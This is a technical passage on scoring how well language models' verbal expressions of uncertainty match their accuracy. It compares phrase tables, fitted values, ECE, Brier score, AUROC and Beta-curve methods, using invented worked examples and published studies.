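A simple remedy is to pull uncertain values toward the model's overall accuracy by adding imaginary answers that are right at that rate. If overall accuracy is 85% and the scorer adds ten imaginary answers, a marker with 7 right out of 10 gets (7 + 8.5) / 20 = 77.5% instead of 70%. A marker with 700 right out of 1,000 gets about 70.1%.

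Collecting more answers is better but can be expensive. Zhou and colleagues found markers in only 5% of answers to a plain prompt. If a tenth of those answers use "probably", a scorer needs about 20,000 questions to see it 100 times. This is a strong reason to merge phrases of similar strength before fitting, or to fit values only for the few most common markers.

### Fitting all the phrases at once

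Duan and colleagues deal with rare phrases, and with answers that contain several markers, in a method called VOCAL. Their prompt asks the model to include uncertainty phrases from a long list in its answer and to report which ones it used. VOCAL starts with a value for every phrase, averages the values of the phrases in each answer, and adjusts them all to minimize this quantity:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\bigl[z_y\log c_y+(1-z_y)\log(1-c_y)\bigr]+\gamma\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2$$

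The first part is the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. For each of the *N* answers, *c*ᵧ is the average value of its phrases, and *z*ᵧ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If "I think" has a value of 0.7 and "likely" has 0.5, an answer with both has *c*ᵧ = 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if that answer is right and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if it is wrong. If every answer has only one phrase, the loss is lowest when each phrase's value equals the share of answers with that phrase that are right, so this part of VOCAL reduces to marker accuracy.

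The second part is a penalty for giving similar phrases different values. *W*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of phrases *i* and *j*, and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to let a rare phrase like "virtually certain" take its value from similar phrases that are more common.

VOCAL measures similarity by spelling, as the share of distinct three-character sequences that two phrases have in common. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of six sequences, a similarity of 0.67, while "likely" and "very likely" share four of nine, or 0.44. "Likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty therefore pulls "likely" toward its opposite, "unlikely", more strongly than toward "very likely", and does nothing to connect it with its near synonym "probable".

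Duan and colleagues fitted the values on 300 questions from each dataset and tested them on 1,000 others. VOCAL generally improved on their human phrase table, with the largest gain for GPT-4o on GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.41 to around 0.6. VOCAL also beat two methods based on the model's text probabilities in five of six comparisons. For Qwen2.5-72B on SciQ, for example, it scored 0.717, while the other two scored 0.568 and 0.555. Once the table exists, scoring a new answer takes no extra computation, whereas methods based on repeated sampling require the model to generate several more answers.

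VOCAL's gain on GSM8K is less impressive than it looks, because reversing the human table, so that "almost certain" counts as the weakest phrase, would do about as well (1 − 0.41 = 0.59). A reversed table could still help a program find errors, but no reader would think to interpret the phrases that way.

The number of training questions matters too. In one test, AUROC rose from about 0.52 with 100 questions, hardly better than chance, to 0.60 with 500.

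### "Likely" at zero

VOCAL's values for GPT-4o on SciQ are far from the ones people give:

| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o and people mean different things by these phrases. If they are right, "likely" in GPT-4o's answers signals that the answer is wrong. But the same numbers could come from a few unrepresentative examples or from unusually hard questions.

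One way to check whether a model gives these words a private meaning is to ask it what they mean. The models that Petridis and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, ranked the phrases in the same order as people do. When GPT-4o converted numbers to phrases and back in their test, it missed by only 7 points on average. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also found that models agree on the order, with "very likely" among the phrases they rate highest. These results are evidence against a private meaning, although a model could define a word correctly and still use it oddly in its answers.

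A phrase's private meaning should also stay the same when the subject changes. Duan and colleagues publish two tables for GPT-3.5, one fitted on SciQ and one on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. "Not completely confident" has a value of 0.760 in the SciQ table and 0.003 in the MedQA table. Within the MedQA table, "most likely" has a value of 1.000, "not definite" 0.999, and "highly likely" 0.008. These values are hard to accept as meanings, even in a private vocabulary.

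Having too few examples could easily produce such values. The GPT-4o table lists 23 phrases from 300 training questions, which is an average of about 13 answers per phrase if the model used one phrase per answer. Models don't use all phrases equally often, so some would have fewer, but the table gives no counts. If "likely" answers are actually right 65% of the time, the chance that every one of them is wrong is 35% with one use, 12% with two and 4% with three. Among 23 phrases, we should expect a few accidents of this kind.

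Averaging the values of the phrases in an answer makes the problem worse. If two phrases always appear together and the answers containing them are right half the time, values of 1 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs average 0.5.

Eight phrases in the GPT-4o table, including "very likely", "because" and "can", have the same value, 0.355. Every value in the table is a multiple of 1/31, and every value in GPT-3.5's SciQ table is a multiple of 1/25. Separate estimates for eight phrases would rarely agree to three decimals, so 0.355 may be a default that was never updated from the data. The values may also have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as Duan and colleagues did with their scores before computing ECE. In that case, the 0.000 for "likely" would mean only that it scored lowest of the phrases in the table.

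Some of the entries aren't expressions of confidence. "Because" and "can" are obvious cases, and the MedQA table includes "best course of action". Even "most likely" is doubtful there, because exam questions ask for "the most likely underlying cause" and a model may just repeat the wording.

Part of the gap could arise because GPT-4o reserves "likely" for the questions hardest for it. A value below its overall accuracy would then be real and useful information. But difficulty can't plausibly explain a value of zero, since even blind guesses on multiple-choice questions are sometimes right. Small samples and the fitting method explain the extreme values better than the idea that the model uses these phrases in its own sense. Publishing the number of right and wrong answers for each phrase would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for these effects.

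When Duan and colleagues tested tables across models, values fitted to one model's answers on SciQ gave AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on other models' answers. The values would not transfer that well if each model's vocabulary were truly private.

### Calibrated by construction

Suppose a model says it is "almost certain" in 1,000 answers and is right in 400 of them. A scorer fits the table on half of these answers and gives the phrase a value of about 40%. In the other half, about 40% are right, so the ECE is close to zero. Yet readers take "almost certain" to mean more than 90%, so anyone who trusted the phrase would be far too confident in these answers.

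The objection is that the method is circular. Fitting defines each phrase's meaning as how often answers using it are right, and the score then measures whether they are right that often. On similar questions they nearly always will be, whatever the phrase, so the score would be the same if the model had written "blue" in place of "almost certain".

A scorer can get a better ECE by ignoring the wording. In the invented example at the start of this section, the model got 69.6% of the first part right and 71% of the second. Assigning a confidence of 69.6% to every answer in the second part would give an ECE of 0.014, compared with 0.038 for the fitted table, but the AUROC would fall from 0.61 to 0.5.

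A constant equal to the model's training accuracy might well have had a lower average error than the 8.2 points Liu and colleagues found on the same dataset. They don't report that comparison, and anyone who repeats the study should. Fitting would also produce large drops in ECE like those Tian and colleagues found on SciQ and TruthfulQA, even if the phrases had no connection with accuracy.

Fitting to accuracy also can't show whether a model uses a phrase in its own sense or is overconfident. When a person says "almost certain" and is right two-thirds of the time, we normally conclude that they were overconfident, not that they have their own definition of the phrase. If GPT-4o's 0.677 for "almost certain" reflects real accuracy, we should call the model overconfident too, unless there is separate evidence of what it meant.

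The fitted table is still the right one for a program that flags doubtful answers, and the scores to report are AUROC on new questions and the error on other datasets.

For a product that people read, the fitted table is more useful alongside a survey than as a replacement for one. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could learn a model's own mapping and translate it for people. If "almost certain" answers are right 68% of the time, the product would show "probably" wherever the model writes "almost certain". Developers would need to recheck the translation whenever the model or the kind of question changes.

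## Computing the calibration score

After assigning a number to each phrase, the scorer still has to choose how to calculate the score, and some choices can reverse the result. This section illustrates the calculation with an invented example in which a model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 640 right. The readers' values are the confidence that survey respondents took each phrase to convey.

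| Wording | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Readers' value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 600 | 420 | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| "Certainly" | 100 | 75 | 75% | 95% | 20 points |
| "Probably" | 200 | 110 | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| "Possibly" | 100 | 35 | 35% | 40% | 5 points |

### ECE, phrase by phrase

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.205

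Plain statements contribute 0.15 of this, or almost three-quarters. The hedges account for only 0.035.

In this example every wording overstates the model's accuracy, so ECE equals average confidence (84.5%) minus overall accuracy (64%). That signed difference is worth reporting next to ECE because it shows the direction of the error.

The groups here are phrases, but many evaluations group answers by confidence value, which can hide errors. Suppose readers give both "I believe" and "I expect" a value of 70%, and the model uses each 100 times. If the "I believe" answers are right 60% of the time and the "I expect" answers 80%, the ECE by phrase is 0.10. Grouping by value combines the two phrases into one group with an accuracy of 70%, so the ECE is zero.

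Grouping by phrase has the opposite problem when phrases are rare. If readers take a phrase to mean 70%, and answers with that phrase are right 70% of the time in the long run, but the model uses it only ten times, its measured accuracy will miss 70% by about 11 points on average, by chance. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 such phrases would get an ECE of about 0.11. This is another reason to merge rare phrases.

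### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. A wrong answer at 95% confidence has a squared error of 0.95² = 0.9025, compared with 0.16 at 40% confidence.

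The squared errors in the example add up as follows:

| Wording | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 420 × 0.0025 | 180 × 0.9025 | 163.50 |
| "Certainly" | 75 × 0.0025 | 25 × 0.9025 | 22.75 |
| "Probably" | 110 × 0.09 | 90 × 0.49 | 54.00 |
| "Possibly" | 35 × 0.36 | 65 × 0.16 | 23.00 |

The total is 263.25, so the Brier score is 0.263, which is bad. Ignoring the wording and giving every answer a 64% chance would score 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. Even giving every answer a 50% chance, without knowing anything about the model, would score 0.25.

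The advantage of the Brier score over ECE is that it is "proper", which means that giving the true probability earns the best expected score. For example, the plain statements are right 70% of the time, so assigning them a value of 95% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725 per answer. Assigning them 70% gives 0.21, which is the lowest, and therefore best, average score that any single value can give.

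A single Brier score doesn't show what went wrong, though. The readers' values might be far from the model's accuracy, or the wording might have little to do with which answers are right. The score can be split to separate these two problems:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\bar a)^2+\bar a(1-\bar a)$$

For each phrase *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of answers, *c*ₖ the readers' value and *a*ₖ the accuracy, while *ā* is the model's overall accuracy. The first term is the cost of wrong numbers, usually called reliability. The second is resolution, which measures how far the accuracy of each phrase is from the overall accuracy. The last term depends only on how many questions the model gets right. In the example:

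0.263 = 0.046 − 0.013 + 0.230

Replacing the readers' values with each phrase's own accuracy removes the first term and lowers the Brier score by 0.046, to 0.217. Even with these values, which are the best possible, the wording improves on a constant 64% by only 0.013, about 6% of the improvement that would come from knowing exactly which answers were right. Nearly two-thirds of that gain comes from "possibly", although the model uses it in only a tenth of its answers.

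The translation that Liu and colleagues suggest could fix the wrong numbers but not the low resolution, because the model would still use the same words for right and wrong answers.

The score of 0.217 is slightly too favorable because it was computed on the same answers used to set the values. With four common wordings the effect is negligible, since chance would add less than 0.001 to the resolution. With 100 phrases used ten times each, chance would add about 0.023, even if the phrases had nothing to do with accuracy. That is more than the real resolution in this example, so a scorer with a long list of phrases should compute resolution on answers that weren't used to set the values.

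### Whether the wording separates right answers from wrong ones

For AUROC, the scorer compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 640 × 360 = 230,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 83,875 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 32,875, and the other 113,650 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives:

(83,875 + 56,825) / 230,400 = 0.61

Almost half the pairs are ties because the example has only three different confidence values. Ties pull AUROC toward 0.5, so a model that uses only a few hedges will usually score lower than one that reports a percentage, even if both are equally able to identify doubtful answers.

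Coarse labels make this worse. Sadi and colleagues put plain statements in the same category as "likely". If a scorer did the same here and also put "probably" in that category, the top category would contain only the 100 "certainly" answers, and AUROC would fall to 0.58.

A simpler test divides the answers into hedged and unhedged. It needs no phrase table at all:

| | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
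|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 155 | 145 | 52% |
| Unhedged | 205 | 495 | 29% |

The odds of error are 155/145 = 1.07 for hedged answers and 205/495 = 0.41 for unhedged ones, which gives an odds ratio of 2.58. Hedged answers are wrong only 1.76 times as often as unhedged ones, so the odds ratio should not be read as a ratio of error rates. The two figures differ because errors are common.

An odds ratio can be anything from zero to infinity, which makes it awkward to compare across models. Yule's Y converts it to a scale from −1 to 1:

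$$Y=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{OR}}-1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{OR}}+1}$$

Here OR is the odds ratio. A Y of zero means that hedging has no connection with error, and a negative value means that hedged answers are right more often than unhedged ones. In the example, Y is (1.607 − 1) / (1.607 + 1) = 0.23. This is the difference in error rates that the same odds ratio would give if the model hedged half its answers and got half of all its answers wrong. About 62% of the hedged answers and 38% of the unhedged ones would then be wrong, a difference of 0.23 before rounding.

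Ulmer and colleagues used Yule's Y to study how social roles affect hedging. They asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different scenarios, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Y varied widely with the scenario. Across their tests, the models ranged from using markers perfectly to using them in reverse, expressing more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones.

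Their version compares strengtheners with hedges, so it leaves out plain statements. In the invented example, this would raise Y from 0.23 to 0.28. It also makes extreme values more likely, because Y is 1 whenever a model has no wrong answers with strengtheners, however badly it hedges. For example, if a model uses strengtheners in five answers, all right, and hedges in 20 answers, half of them right, Y is 1. Adding half an answer to each of the four counts, a standard correction for empty cells, lowers Y to 0.54. Anyone who reports Y should also give the four counts.

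Yule's Y also does not depend on how often a model hedges. In the data from Sadi and colleagues, 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones were wrong, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.6 and a Y of 0.24, almost the same as in the example. But the models hedged only about one answer in six, so most of the wrong answers had no hedge, and AUROC was 0.56.

### What a plain statement is worth

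The biggest choice in the example is the 95% for plain statements. Published phrase tables have no agreed value for them, and there are at least three defensible ways to handle them:

| Treatment of plain statements | ECE |
|---|---|
| Value of 95% | 0.205 |
| Value of 80% | 0.115 |
| Left out | 0.1375 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. If *v* is the value assigned to a plain statement, the ECE is 0.055 + 0.6 × |*v* − 0.70|, so above 70%, each 10-point increase in *v* raises the ECE by 0.06.

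The confidence value assigned to plain statements can decide which of two models scores better. Suppose a second model says "probably" in every answer and is right 52% of the time. Its ECE is 0.18 regardless of that value. The first model's ECE is higher than 0.18 if plain statements are counted as 95% confidence, and lower if they are counted as 80%. The order changes at about 91%, and a scorer could reasonably choose a value on either side.

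Some evidence supports giving plain statements a high value. When Tao and colleagues asked for ten sentences that expressed "high confidence" in a pianist's age, eight of the ten in their printed example were plain statements, and the other two added a word like "exactly". People also rely on plain statements about as much as on strengtheners. But the raters in Tao and colleagues' study gave one plain statement an average of only 78, which would make the ECE in the example 0.103.

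Leaving plain statements out avoids the choice but creates a worse problem. Half of the model's 360 errors are plain statements, so the score would omit half the cases in which a user could be misled. A model could also improve its score by dropping hedges from its worst answers. If this model stated its 100 "certainly" answers plainly, its ECE on the remaining hedges would fall from 0.1375 to 0.117, although readers would trust its answers just as much as before.

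It is best to include plain statements and show the ECE for a range of values assigned to them. The odds ratio and the resolution don't depend on the value, and AUROC depends only on where plain statements rank. AUROC is 0.61 if they tie with "certainly", 0.62 if they rank between "certainly" and "probably", and 0.54 if they rank below "probably".

### Refusals

Suppose the same model also declines to answer another 200 questions. The scorer can leave these refusals out, or count them as wrong answers with zero confidence. A scorer who uses a rater prompt that gives refusals the maximum score, like the one from Yona and colleagues, could also end up counting them as wrong answers with full confidence by mistake:

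| Treatment of refusals | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.205 | 0.61 |
| Zero confidence | 0.171 | 0.75 |
| Full confidence | 0.338 | 0.39 |

Tao and colleagues mix the first two conventions, leaving refusals out of ECE but giving them zero confidence in AUROC. They argue that declining to answer is a way of separating what a model knows from what it doesn't. That is fair, but the two scores then cover different sets of questions. In this case ECE would be 0.205 and AUROC 0.75, and a reader might conclude that the model's hedges are fairly informative, even though all of the improvement in AUROC over 0.61 comes from the refusals.

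The AUROC of 0.75 also doesn't depend on whether the refusals were sensible. It would be the same if the model could have answered all 200 questions correctly. To check whether the refusals were sensible, a scorer can ask the refused questions again, tell the model to give its best guess, and compare the accuracy of those guesses with that of the other answers.

Leaving refusals out of both scores keeps them from affecting the measure of hedging, but the scorer then has to report how many there were. Sadi and colleagues call the share of questions that a model answers its coverage, and the error rate among those answers its selective risk. Their results show why both are necessary. When they removed the subject from each question, selective risk rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3% because the models often asked for clarification instead of answering. As a share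 of all questions, wrong answers fell from 38.5% to 34.5%.

### One hedge for every answer

The easiest way to get a low ECE is to hedge every answer the same way. In Duan and colleagues' phrase table, "I think it's" stands for 63% confidence. If the model in the example began all 1,000 answers with "I think it's", its average confidence would be 63% and its accuracy 64%, for an ECE of 0.01.

This ECE is a twentieth of the original, but AUROC falls from 0.61 to 0.5, and users can no longer pick out the "possibly" answers to check first.

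The Brier score by itself doesn't reveal the problem either. It improves from 0.263 to 0.2305 because removing the overconfidence lowers the score more than losing the little information in the original wording raises it. Only splitting the score into its components shows that the penalty for miscalibrated numbers and the resolution both fall almost to zero. The odds ratio can't be computed because no unhedged answers are left.

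A developer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the lowest ECE may well choose, without meaning to cheat, one that makes the model hedge everything. The ECE stays low only while accuracy stays near 63%. On easier questions that the model gets right 90% of the time, the same phrase would give an ECE of 0.27.

### A ranking instead of a phrase table

A scorer can also rank the possible outcomes instead of assigning numbers to phrases. OpenAI (2025) does this in its Model Spec, a public document describing how the company's models should behave. Its ranking, from best to worst, is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

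The Model Spec also tells models to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. So the ranking suits the kind of answer OpenAI wants. The ranking treats a plain statement as confident. In one example, a model gives the wrong value for a hash (a code computed from a piece of text), and the Model Spec marks the wrong value stated plainly as worse than the same value after "I believe it's".

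This ranking is from the October 27, 2025 version of the document. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026, when it removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Anyone who uses the ranking should therefore give the version date.

OpenAI ranks the five outcomes but does not assign them points, so we often can't tell from the ranking which of two models is better. If the model in the example gave the same answers but never hedged, it would have more confident right answers (640 instead of 495) but also more confident wrong ones (360 instead of 205). Under the ranking, the first change is an improvement and the second makes the model worse, but without points we can't tell which matters more.

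Here are two invented sets of points that both respect the ranking:

| Outcome | Answers | Equal steps | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, right | 495 | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged, right | 145 | 1 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged, wrong | 155 | −1 | −1 |
| Confident, wrong | 205 | −2 | −4 |
| **Average, with hedges** | | **0.57** | **0.16** |
| **Average, without hedges** | | **0.56** | **−0.16** |

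With equal steps, hedging makes almost no difference. With a heavier penalty for confident errors, it is clearly worthwhile.

The points also determine when a model should hedge. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. With equal steps, a confident answer earns 4*p* − 2 points on average, a hedged answer earns 2*p* − 1, and not answering earns 0. A confident answer is therefore best when *p* is above 50%, and not answering is best when *p* is below 50%. Hedging is never the best choice, so a model trained on these points would learn not to hedge.

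With the heavier penalty, a confident answer earns 6*p* − 4, and hedging is now best when *p* is between 50% and 75%. By this standard, the model in the example was right to hedge its "probably" answers, which are correct 55% of the time, but it should have withheld its "possibly" answers. It should also have hedged its plain statements, since only 70% of them are correct.

The ranking is a flawed measure of calibration because it treats "probably" and "almost certainly not" as the same kind of answer, and because it mixes calibration with accuracy, since a model can raise its score by getting more questions right. It can also reward a model for hedging every answer. If the model hedged all 1,000 answers, it would average 0.28 under either set of points, which is worse than 0.57 but better than 0.16. A scorer who uses points should choose them before seeing the results and explain how harmful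 a confident error would be where people will use the model.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the table of counts at the start of this example, with the number of right and wrong answers for each wording and the number of refusals. Anyone who disagrees with a reader value can then put in their own and recompute every score. The scores should come with intervals, which for the example are approximately:

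| Score | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, plain statements at 95% | 0.205 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| ECE, plain statements at 80% | 0.115 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Brier score minus that of a constant 64% | 0.033 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Odds ratio for error, hedged against unhedged | 2.58 | 1.95 to 3.41 |
| Yule's Y | 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.30 |

The intervals for the two ECEs don't overlap, even though both ECEs describe the same answers. The intervals reflect only chance variation in which questions were in the test. They leave out uncertainty about what the phrases mean to readers, which matters more here. Collecting 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would narrow both intervals but leave the difference between the ECEs as large as before.

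Each phrase's accuracy needs an interval too. The Wilson interval for "possibly" runs from 26% to 45%, which includes the readers' value of 40%, so the data don't show that the model overuses the word. For "probably" it runs from 48% to 62%, well below the readers' value of 70%. The interval for plain statements (66–74%) falls within the one for "certainly" (66–82%), so it isn't clear that the model is any more accurate when it says "certainly".

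These intervals assume that the answers are independent. That assumption fails if several models answer the same questions, or if one model answers each question several times, because a hard question will produce several errors at once. Bootstrapping by question corrects for this. The scorer draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, includes all the answers to each question drawn, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the recomputed scores form the interval.

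Sadi and colleagues did this for the difference in error rate between their easiest and hardest groups of questions, which five models answered. The difference was 38.2 points, with an interval from 23.3 to 52.2. Treating every answer as independent would have given a much narrower interval, because the study had more than a thousand answers but only 142 questions.

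## Scoring a phrase as a range of probabilities

A phrase table gives "possibly" a single value, such as 40%, which doesn't show how much readers disagree about what it means. Tao and colleagues trained a rater that predicts the average of readers' interpretations. They call using the average suboptimal and suggest predicting the full distribution instead, but say this is hard to do for the variety of hedges that models write.

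*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) replaces each phrase's single value with a curve, and Yeh and colleagues fit a curve to each whole answer.

### Describing readers with two numbers

Both teams use the Beta distribution, a curve from 0% to 100% that is higher where readings are more common. Two positive numbers, *α* and *β*, set its shape. The mean, *α*/(*α* + *β*), is the typical reading. The sum *α* + *β* is the concentration, which is higher when readers agree more.

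The curve can be fitted from the average *m* and variance *v* of readers' numbers:

$$\alpha+\beta=\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1,\qquad \alpha=m(\alpha+\beta)$$

If readers' numbers for "possibly" average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the concentration is 0.24/0.04 − 1 = 5, and the curve is Beta(2, 3). Here it is between two other curves with the same mean:

| Curve | Concentration | Standard deviation | Readers above 60% |
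|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(20, 30) | 50 | 7 points | Under 1% |
| Beta(2, 3) | 5 | 20 points | 18% |
| Beta(0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 35 points | 32% |

A phrase table would give all three phrases a value of 40%. But if people act on an answer only when they think it is more than 60% likely to be right, almost nobody acts on an answer with the first phrase, while nearly a third act on one with the last.

A Beta distribution can fit poorly when readers split into two groups. If half of readers take "possible" to mean 17% and half take it to mean 67%, the fitted curve is one broad hump, which wrongly implies that many readers chose values near 42%. A scorer who has each reader's answers can avoid this by using them directly.

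### Calibration error with overlapping curves

Ordinary ECE puts each answer in one group. Wang and colleagues spread each answer over the whole scale, in proportion to the height of its phrase's curve. At each confidence level *s*, they calculate the share of answers that are right, counting each answer by the height of its curve there:

$$\hat r(s)=\frac{\sum_n f_n(s)\,y_n}{\sum_n f_n(s)},\qquad \mathrm{ECE}=\int_0^1\bigl|\hat r(s)-s\bigr|\,\hat f(s)\,ds$$

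Here *f*ₙ is the curve for answer *n*, *y*ₙ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *f̂* is the average of all the curves. In practice they divide the scale into 100 equal intervals. If each curve is a spike at a single value, the result is ordinary ECE.

The generalised score can disagree sharply with the ordinary one. Suppose a model uses two phrases equally often. Readers' curves are Beta(2, 1) for the stronger phrase, with a mean of 67%, and Beta(1, 2) for the weaker one, with a mean of 33%:

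| Stronger phrase right | Weaker phrase right | Ordinary ECE | Generalised ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.33 | 0 |

The generalised score can be poor when answers using each phrase are correct exactly as often as the phrase's average reading suggests (first row), and perfect when accuracy is far from the average reading for both phrases (second row).

This is because the generalised score pools readings across phrases. When a reader takes an answer to be 80% likely, the answer has a four-in-five chance of containing the stronger phrase. In the second row that phrase is always right, so answers read as 80% likely are right 80% of the time. In the first row they are right only 60% of the time. The generalised score therefore shows whether a randomly chosen reading can be trusted. To check whether a phrase is right as often as its average reading suggests, a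 scorer needs ordinary ECE instead.

### What the method found for radiologists

Wang and colleagues first applied this to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, each pair from scans taken within 12 hours of each other. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report, which is based on a more detailed scan, as the truth. A language model extracted each condition and the phrase attached to it, with an accuracy of 97% on X-ray reports and 91% on CT reports. Because CT reports also contain hedges, the researchers represented the truth as the share of the CT phrase's curve above 50%, instead of as a yes or no.

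The curves came from a survey of 142 radiologists. According to MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, the curve for "consistent with" is steep between 90% and 100%, while the curve for "may represent" is broad and centered on 50%. Of the radiologists, 17.6% placed "possibly" at 10–25%, 16.9% placed it at 25–75%, and a few placed it lower or higher. These shares add up to only about 40% because the survey asked which phrase radiologists preferred at each level of confidence, and most never chose "possibly". The curves therefore describe how radiologists write, which may differ from how other doctors read their reports.

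The radiologists were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. They also tended to be underconfident with weak phrases like "possibly" and overconfident with strong ones like "likely". Wang and colleagues note that this fits earlier research on how people perceive probabilities.

But the method could produce some of that second pattern. In the first row of the invented example, where each phrase's accuracy matches its average reading, readings of 80% are right 60% of the time and readings of 20% are right 40% of the time. Broad, overlapping curves mix strong and weak phrases at every level, which makes high readings look overconfident and low ones underconfident. A table comparing each phrase's accuracy with its average reading would show how much of the pattern is real.

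### Advice on which phrase to use instead

Wang and colleagues also use the generalised ECE to suggest better wording. For each pair of phrases, they calculate how much the ECE would change if one phrase replaced the other, then divide that change by the replaced phrase's share of all phrases. If "likely" makes up 20% of the phrases and changing it to "may" would cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.11, the result is −0.04/0.2 = −0.2.

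They then use optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one set of places to another, to decide what share of each phrase's uses to change. A penalty discourages large changes in the overall mix of phrases. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the advice was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may". This change improved both ECE and the Brier score on reports they had not used to derive the advice. They did not test whether radiologists could follow the advice.

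The method can recommend changing, say, 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe", but it can't identify which 30%. Choosing them at random would make the wording less informative. Wang and colleagues chose settings that make such partial changes rare. They also warn against changing every "present" to "maybe", which would make the reports much less useful even if it improved calibration.

### What it found for language models

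Wang and colleagues also had language models answer the SciQ and TruthfulQA questions and choose one of 12 phrases, from "impossible" to "definitely", for how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-4o supplied both the phrases and their curves. Some of the results use the full curves, and others use only each curve's mean:

| Model | SciQ: means | SciQ: curves | TruthfulQA: means | TruthfulQA: curves |
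|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The comparison is rough, since the models' accuracy differs by up to two points between the two sets of results. Still, the curves change each ECE by at most 0.04. In both versions, the models rank in the same order on SciQ, and all three are much worse calibrated on TruthfulQA than on SciQ.

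The source of the curves matters more. With phrases and curves from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of people, the ECEs were 0.19 to 0.22 on SciQ and 0.37 to 0.44 on TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues conclude that it works better to let a model propose and define its own phrases. That makes sense if a program will interpret the phrases, but people may not understand them the way GPT-4o defines them.

Replacing phrases helped most where calibration was poor. On TruthfulQA, it cut the ECE based on means from 0.22 to 0.10 for GPT-4o and from 0.25 to 0.04 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SciQ, where both models were already well calibrated, it raised the ECE by 0.01. Standard methods that correct the numbers did about as well, but they don't produce a new phrase.

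### Faithfulness divergence

Yeh and colleagues rate whole answers, so they can handle several hedges in one sentence. Three small models each rate the answer three times, and the researchers fit a Beta distribution to the nine ratings. Each model's prompt includes human ratings from Tao and colleagues' data.

Their score, faithfulness divergence (FD), measures how surprising it is to learn whether the answer was right. If it was right, they add 1 to *α*, and if it was wrong, they add 1 to *β*. They then measure how far the curve has moved and multiply by the concentration:

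$$\mathrm{FD}=(\alpha+\beta)\times\mathrm{KL}(\text{updated curve}\,\|\,\text{original curve})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose an answer with an average reading of 80% turns out to be wrong. If readers mostly agree and the curve is Beta(8, 2), the curve becomes Beta(8, 3) and the mean drops only to 73%. The KL is 0.18 and the concentration is 10, so FD is 10 × 0.18 = 1.8. If readers are divided and the curve is Beta(0.8, 0.2), the mean drops to 40%. The KL is higher, at 0.90, but the concentration is only 1, so FD is 0.9.

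Without the multiplication, the divided readers would get the higher score. Yeh and colleagues want the opposite, on the grounds that a firmly held mistake should count for more. They illustrate this with four groups of answers from Llama 3.1 8B to questions about short passages:

| Group | Average reading | Concentration | FD | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, agreed, wrong | 81% | 25.8 | 2.93 | 0.68 |
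| Unconfident, agreed, right | 45% | 6.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Confident, divided, wrong | 66% | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Unconfident, divided, right | 43% | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

(The expected Brier score is the ordinary Brier score averaged over the curve.)

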